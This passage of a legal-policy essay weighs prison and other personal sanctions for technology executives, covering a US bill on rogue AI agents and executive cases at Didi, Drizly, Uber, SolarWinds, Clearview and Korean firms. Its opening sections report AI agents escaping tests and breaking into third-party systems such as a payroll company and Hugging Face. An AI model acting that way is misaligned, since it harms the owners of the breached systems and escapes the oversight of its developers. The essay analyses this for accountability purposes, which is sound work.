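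Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees, arguing that only the first company whose agent broke into something could say it didn't know this was possible. His argument has grown stronger as incidents have accumulated. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI has now notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activities. Still, knowing that an agent may break in somewhere is good evidence of recklessness or negligence, while current law requires something closer to knowing that it is breaking into a payroll company now.

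The Hawley–Murphy bill would remove this obstacle, since the company had reason to know from the March log what its agent could do. To convict the head of research, a prosecutor would still have to prove several other points. Suppose the prosecutor has a 95 per cent chance of proving that the agent did the damage, 50 per cent that the head of research counts as a developer or operator, 80 per cent that she had reason to know of the danger, and 50 per cent that her safeguards were unreasonable. If these chances are independent, the chance of convicting her is 19 per cent.

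If the bill plainly covered any executive with the power to stop the test, that chance would double to 38 per cent. If an accepted standard for testing agents also raised the last figure to 80 per cent, the chance would reach 61 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how clearer definitions and standards could make punishment far more likely without a longer sentence.

The chief executive would be harder to convict than the head of research. He had the power to stop the tests, but no warning had reached him. Under a negligence standard, the case would depend on whether he should have required reports of escapes, and he could say he had hired a head of research for that purpose.

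### Objections to prison for AI executives

Hawley pressed his case at a Senate hearing on 30 September. Altman declined an invitation to attend, which OpenAI said it had received only the previous Friday, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The company told Roll Call it wanted to work with Congress on a law that "materially raises the safety bar", but did not say whether the law should punish executives.

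Two of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the committee, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, worried that regulation would let China overtake the United States. The worry is reasonable if executives respond to the threat of prison by delaying every release. But accidents also cause delays, and OpenAI says it slowed development after its agents' break-ins. Chinese executives also face personal fines and bans after fatal workplace accidents. A narrow offence, limited to running an agent without reasonable safeguards after a known escape, would probably delay American companies by days or weeks.

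A more serious problem for developers is that testing could create evidence against them. A company that discovers its agent can hack has the knowledge that makes it liable, while a company that never looked may not. This objection is strong against Hawley's version of the legal test but much weaker against the "reason to know" version. Even under that version, a prosecutor will find it easier to convict a company that kept full records. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring every large developer to run the same basic tests, so that none gained by avoiding the results.

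Critics of using criminal law are concerned instead about intent. At the same Senate hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in reports of the July breach, they would read like a criminal indictment. He was right that the conduct was serious, but the substitution adds a person who chose to break in, which is the one thing a prosecutor lacks. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that legal and technology experts at a Congressional Internet Caucus event in October warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent committed an unlawful act. They also pointed to harder cases, such as a freely available model that several parties have modified.

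Ohm told the senators that criminal law has a place but that the need to prove intent could limit it, and he urged Congress to make developers strictly liable. He also thinks existing consumer protection and negligence law can help. Advocates of prison sentences can reply that some criminal laws require only recklessness, as the experts at the October event acknowledged, and that civil damages may not worry a billionaire founder.

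Bailey objects that hacking law is supposed to be neutral about technology, so a special provision for AI agents would fit it badly. Legislators could avoid this by punishing anyone who recklessly runs software that breaks into other people's systems, whether or not it uses AI. Courts would then not have to decide what an AI agent is, but the rule might worry security researchers who study ordinary malware. They were complaining that hacking law was too broad before AI agents became an issue, so they would need a clear exemption for careful work.

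## Rules on personal data and data security

Most AI offences that could send a chief executive to prison exist only in bills, but regulators and courts have already sanctioned several technology leaders over personal data. The table lists the main cases.

| Person | Outcome | What the authority had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng Wei and Liu Qing, who ran the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi | Fine of 1 million yuan each (2022) | Management responsibility for the violations |
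| James Cory Rellas, chief executive of the US alcohol delivery company Drizly | Ten-year duty to protect data, even at later companies (2023) | That he controlled the company's security practices or took part in them |
| Joseph Sullivan, security chief of Uber | Dismissal, then a conviction and three years' probation | Intent to obstruct an investigation, and concealment of a crime he knew of |
| Timothy Brown, security chief of the US software company SolarWinds | None: the regulator dropped the case (2025) | Mainly that he had misled investors knowingly or recklessly |
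| Directors of Clearview AI, a US face-recognition company | None known | Knowledge of a breach, power to stop it and failure to do so |
| Heads of several Korean companies | Loss of their posts (2025) | Nothing |

### Didi's two executives

In July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). It also fined Cheng, the company's founder and chief executive, and Liu, its president. Webster (2022) translated the decision and the regulator's answers to journalists in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses*. Didi had committed 16 kinds of violation since June 2015, including collecting 107 million pieces of facial recognition data from passengers and storing nearly 58 million drivers' national identity numbers without encryption.

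The regulator explained the personal fines in one sentence, saying that Cheng and Liu "had management responsibility for the illegal activities". It published no account of what either had known or decided. Still, they probably had the power to prevent the violations, since headquarters set the data rules for every part of the business and had seven years to change them.

Outsiders can't tell how much of the punishment in the Didi case was for violating users' privacy. The company had reportedly ignored government warnings to delay its listing on a US stock exchange, and the regulator kept its findings on national security secret.

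### What Chinese law allows

Two laws set most of the personal penalties. The *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (translated by DigiChina) governs how companies use personal data. The *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (translated by CSET, 2026), as amended from 1 January 2026, covers network protection.

| Violation | Fine on the company | Fine on each responsible person | Ban on senior posts? |
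|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of personal data | Up to 1 million yuan if it refuses to correct the fault | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | No |
| Grave misuse of personal data | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue | 100,000 to 1 million yuan | Possible, for a set period |
| Poor network security that causes a large data leak | 500,000 to 2 million yuan | 50,000 to 200,000 yuan | No |
| Poor network security with exceptionally severe consequences | 2 million to 10 million yuan | 200,000 to 1 million yuan | No |

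Both laws penalise whoever was "directly responsible", and these provisions don't mention intent or negligence. But since 2021 a general law on administrative penalties has let people avoid a fine by proving that they were not at fault. This is close to a negligence standard with the burden of proof on the accused.

The Cybersecurity Law also requires companies to name the people responsible for security and keep network logs for at least six months, which should make it easier to establish who failed to act. It can ban people from network security jobs for five years or for life, but only if they attacked a network or helped someone else do so. Managers who fail to protect a network face fines instead.

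An AI company whose agent broke into someone else's network might be treated more harshly. If a company commits an intrusion that falls short of a crime, the police can detain the responsible managers for up to 15 days, and the five-year ban then applies to them. To use this rule after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the police would have to treat the agent's act as the company's own, as Diamantis proposes for American law.

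### A fine too small to notice

Didi's fine was 8,026 times as large as Cheng's. The company's fine came to more than 4 per cent of its annual revenue, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022), which valued each personal fine at $148,000. The personal fines were the highest the law allowed.

Cheng could easily afford his fine. He held about 76 million shares, or 6.5 per cent, in May 2025, according to Insider Monkey's *Filing Details* (2025), an automated summary of an official filing. Even at $10 a share, less than a fifth of the price Didi planned for its 2021 listing, they would be worth about $760 million, some 5,000 times the fine. Other senior managers may have been rich too. Didi's *Issuer Free Writing Prospectus* (2021) reports that shortly before the listing the company let some unnamed senior managers take full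 ownership of share options early, at an accounting cost of $3 billion.

The company's fine probably cost Cheng much more than his personal fine. If he owned 6.5 per cent of Didi in 2022, his share of the company's fine was about 520 million yuan, more than 500 times what he was fined personally. So for a founder with a large stake, a company fine can be the stronger deterrent. A personal fine of 1 million yuan would matter far more to a salaried manager. If she earned 500,000 yuan a year, it would take two years' pay.

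China's workplace accident rules partly avoid this problem by setting the fine as a share of the officer's annual income. But such a fine might not trouble a founder who takes a small salary and has most of his wealth in shares. The law allowed a ban from senior posts, which would have been a more serious penalty for Cheng, but the regulator announced none. DiDi's *Board of Directors* still listed him as chairman and chief executive in July 2026. Liu was no longer president but remained in senior management as head of personnel, according to DiDi's *Our Team*.

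### A duty that moves with the executive

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, used a different kind of sanction against Rellas, Drizly's co-founder. *In the Matter of Drizly, LLC* contains the FTC's complaint and order. In April 2018 Drizly gave one of its executives access to its software code for a one-day programming event and did not remove it afterwards. The executive had used the same seven-character password for other accounts. In July 2020 a hacker logged in with his details, which had been stolen in an unrelated breach, found the credentials for Drizly's customer database in the code, and took the records of 2.5 million people. Drizly learned from media reports that its customers' accounts were for sale.

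Drizly had been warned in 2018, when an employee accidentally exposed similar credentials and outsiders used the company's servers to mine cryptocurrency. The FTC alleged that Rellas nevertheless hired senior executives for seven areas, including marketing and personnel, but none for data security. It also alleged that he had the authority to control the company's security practices or took part in them. He settled without admitting or denying this, so no court ruled on it.

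The order didn't fine Rellas. For ten years, he must make sure that any company holding data on at least 25,000 consumers has a full security programme within 180 days if he is its majority owner, chief executive or a senior officer responsible for security. The company must assess its risks at least once a year and test for weaknesses every four months. When the FTC announced the proposed order, it explained that executives often change companies despite blemishes on their record. Uber, which had bought Drizly in 2021, closed it in 2024, but Rellas's duty lasts until January 2033.

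This sanction suits the failure well because a chief executive may not know how his engineers store passwords, but he can hire someone to oversee security. A careful executive would also lose little by it, since a company with that much customer data needs a security programme anyway. For the same reason, it is a weak deterrent, and its main use is to prevent a repeat of the failure.

Christine Wilson, then an FTC commissioner, objected to naming Rellas, arguing that the agency was substituting its judgement about a company's priorities for that of the people running it. Her objection is reasonable when an executive has to choose between two good uses of money, but it is less persuasive here because Drizly had already had one incident and the FTC thought any of several cheap measures, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, would probably have prevented the breach.

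A better criticism is that the FTC has been inconsistent. According to Axios' *FTC targets Drizly CEO in proposed order following 2020 data breach* (2022), critics had faulted the agency for not naming Mark Zuckerberg in its settlement over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Drizly, whose CEO the FTC did name, had about 360 employees. The head of a smaller company seems easier to sanction in data protection, as in workplace safety.

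### Uber's hidden breach

Joseph Sullivan was convicted of covering up a breach at Uber, not of poor security. According to the appeal court's opinion, *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), the FTC was already investigating Uber over a 2014 breach when hackers got in again in October 2016. They used login keys they found in the company's code, much as the first hacker had, and took the names and driving licence numbers of about 600,000 people. Across all types of data, the breach affected 57 million customers and drivers, according to *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* (Dissent, 2025).

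Sullivan had testified to the FTC about Uber's data security. Instead of telling the agency about the new breach, he and his staff paid the hackers $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement described the theft as research under Uber's programme for rewarding people who report security flaws. Sullivan also approved statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it wasn't. When Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him falsely that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, dismissed him and made the breach public.

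The jury convicted Sullivan of obstruction and misprision. To prove obstruction, prosecutors had to show that he knew of the FTC's investigation and intentionally tried to impede it for an improper purpose. Misprision means concealing a felony that one knows somebody else has committed. Sullivan argued that the agreement had made the hackers' access lawful, but the court held that a company can't authorise a break-in after it has happened.

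He also argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. McKeown did not decide whether that mattered, because Uber had such a duty, and a person who wilfully causes a company to break its duty can be guilty himself. This could be important for AI, where reporting duties nearly always fall on the company. If a federal agency was already investigating an AI company, an executive who hid from the agency that an AI agent had escaped could face the same charge, without any new law on AI. But the charge requires an investigation that she knows about.

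Sullivan may have had some power to prevent the breach, since he had been in charge of security for over a year and the hackers exploited a known weakness. But prosecutors only had to show what he did after the breach, not that he had been careless before it. He controlled his response, and it left a paper trail. It is usually much easier to prove that someone hid a failure than that they should have prevented it.

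Sullivan had told Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, that the hackers had signed the agreement. Prosecutors never charged Kalanick, and the judge asked why at Sullivan's sentencing hearing. Sullivan faced up to five years in prison for obstruction alone but received probation. He has asked the US Supreme Court to review his conviction, and the request was still pending in June 2026, according to MLex's *Former Uber security chief pushes for US Supreme Court review of conviction* (2026).

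### The case against SolarWinds' security chief

Russian government hackers hid malicious code in SolarWinds' software, which many companies and US agencies used. The attack was discovered in 2020, and in 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and Timothy Brown. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the SEC alleged that they knew about specific security weaknesses and did not tell investors.

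Brown had warned in internal presentations that the company's security left it very vulnerable. The SEC used these warnings as evidence that he knew the company's public claims about its security were false. It did not sue the chief executive, who had more control over the budget for fixing the problems. Brown had some influence over what the company told customers, so there was some basis for the case against him. But the case gave security staff elsewhere a reason to put less in writing, as Danish pilots and controllers seem to have done when their reports could become public.

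In 2024 a judge dismissed most of the SEC's claims but let it pursue the allegation that a security statement on the company's website was false. The agency dropped the rest in November 2025, after Brown had been a defendant for two years. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) states that the decision was made "in the exercise of its discretion" and does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases. The SEC can't bring the same claims again.

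A head of AI safety could easily end up in Brown's position, because she writes the company's most candid warnings and may also have to approve its public safety claims. Regulators could reduce this risk by first asking who had the power to act on her warnings and whether that person did.

### Clearview's directors

Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from the internet without permission, and it sells police forces a tool that searches these photographs to identify people. Penalties under European data protection law are mostly fines on companies, and these have worked badly against Clearview, which has no office in the European Union and disputes that the law applies to it. France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it another €30.5 million in 2024.

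The Dutch regulator then began examining whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. Its chairman said directors are already liable if they know the company is breaking the law, have the authority to stop it and fail to do so. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. Neither effort is known to have led to a penalty.

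Once several regulators have published decisions that a database is illegal, it should be easy to prove that a director who keeps running it knew their view, though she may still argue that they were wrong. Collecting the penalty is harder. If she never travels to Europe and keeps no money there, she is nearly as hard to reach as her company, although the risk of arrest on a trip there might worry her more than an unpaid company fine.

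### Resignations in Korea

In South Korea, companies replaced leaders after data breaches faster than courts could have acted. SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, disclosed in April 2025 that hackers had stolen SIM card data on about 23 million customers. The privacy regulator fined it a record 134.8 billion won (about $97 million) in August, and the company replaced its chief executive, Ryu Young-sang, in October. The change was part of an annual reshuffle, so the breach may not have been the only reason, and Ryu moved to another senior job in the group. The chief executive of Lotte Card also resigned after a breach that year, and the head of KT, another mobile operator, said he would not seek a new term.

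The online retailer Coupang announced in November 2025 that someone had obtained data from 33.7 million customer accounts. Park Dae-jun, who ran the Korean business, resigned less than two weeks later. The suspect was a former employee who had apparently kept a key for generating logins, so the breach might not have happened if the company had cancelled the key when he left. Park was senior enough to insist that the company cancel departing employees' keys. But Bom Kim, the founder, who controls the American parent company, kept his position.

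Ryu's responsibility was also partial. Investigators found that the hackers had first entered SK Telecom's network in 2021, a few months before he took over. He couldn't have stopped that, but he led the company for more than three years while nobody noticed them. Under a reasonable steps test, a regulator would ask what he had done in those years to look for intruders.

In early 2026 the Korean parliament amended the country's data protection law to make chief executives ultimately responsible for protecting personal data. It also raised the maximum company fine from 3 to 10 per cent of turnover for the most serious or repeated breaches. The new duty makes it harder for a chief executive to claim that someone else was responsible for data protection, as Aricell's head tried to do with factory safety.

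### AI training data

No regulator or court seems to have sanctioned the leader of a frontier developer over the data used to train its models. The nearest precedent involves Alexander Nix, who ran Cambridge Analytica. A researcher used data that an app had collected from Facebook users to train a model that predicted their personalities. In 2019 Nix and the researcher accepted FTC orders to delete the data and anything derived from it. Nix was also banned from running British companies for seven years, but for offering clients services such as bribery stings, not for misusing data.

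Otherwise, regulators have penalized companies. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete face-recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

Many rules on training data would be easier to enforce against a person than a duty to build a safe model. A court can decide whether a company had permission to use a set of medical records, or whether it deleted them when ordered to. There are also often good records of who downloaded or paid for the files. When authors sued Anthropic over pirated books, the judge could name the co-founder who had downloaded millions of them in 2021. Anthropic settled that copyright case for $1.5 billion, without any penalty for him. In January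 2026 music publishers named him and Dario Amodei as defendants in another copyright suit, though this is only an accusation.

It is much harder to show that anyone was seriously harmed. After the Drizly breach, the FTC knew whose records the hacker had taken and could see them for sale. Suppose an AI company trains a model on 10 million people's posts in a health forum, and each person loses privacy worth $2 to them. The total harm is $20 million, but almost nobody would sue over $2, and most would never learn that the company had used their posts. No single event would count as a serious incident, so a law that sanctions leaders only after serious incidents would never apply.

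Legislators could sanction an executive for things she controls, such as approving a dataset without checking where it came from, ignoring an order to delete it, or publishing a false account of the company's sources. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, so the EU would only need to make a named executive responsible for the summary's accuracy.

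For a first failure to check a data source, an order like the one against Rellas seems appropriate. It would require the executive to keep a register of data sources at her current company and any later one. Fines and bans would be better reserved for executives who lie about their sources. Removing one person's data from a finished model can require retraining it, which costs perhaps $100 million or more, so an executive who finds illegal data late has a strong reason to hide it.
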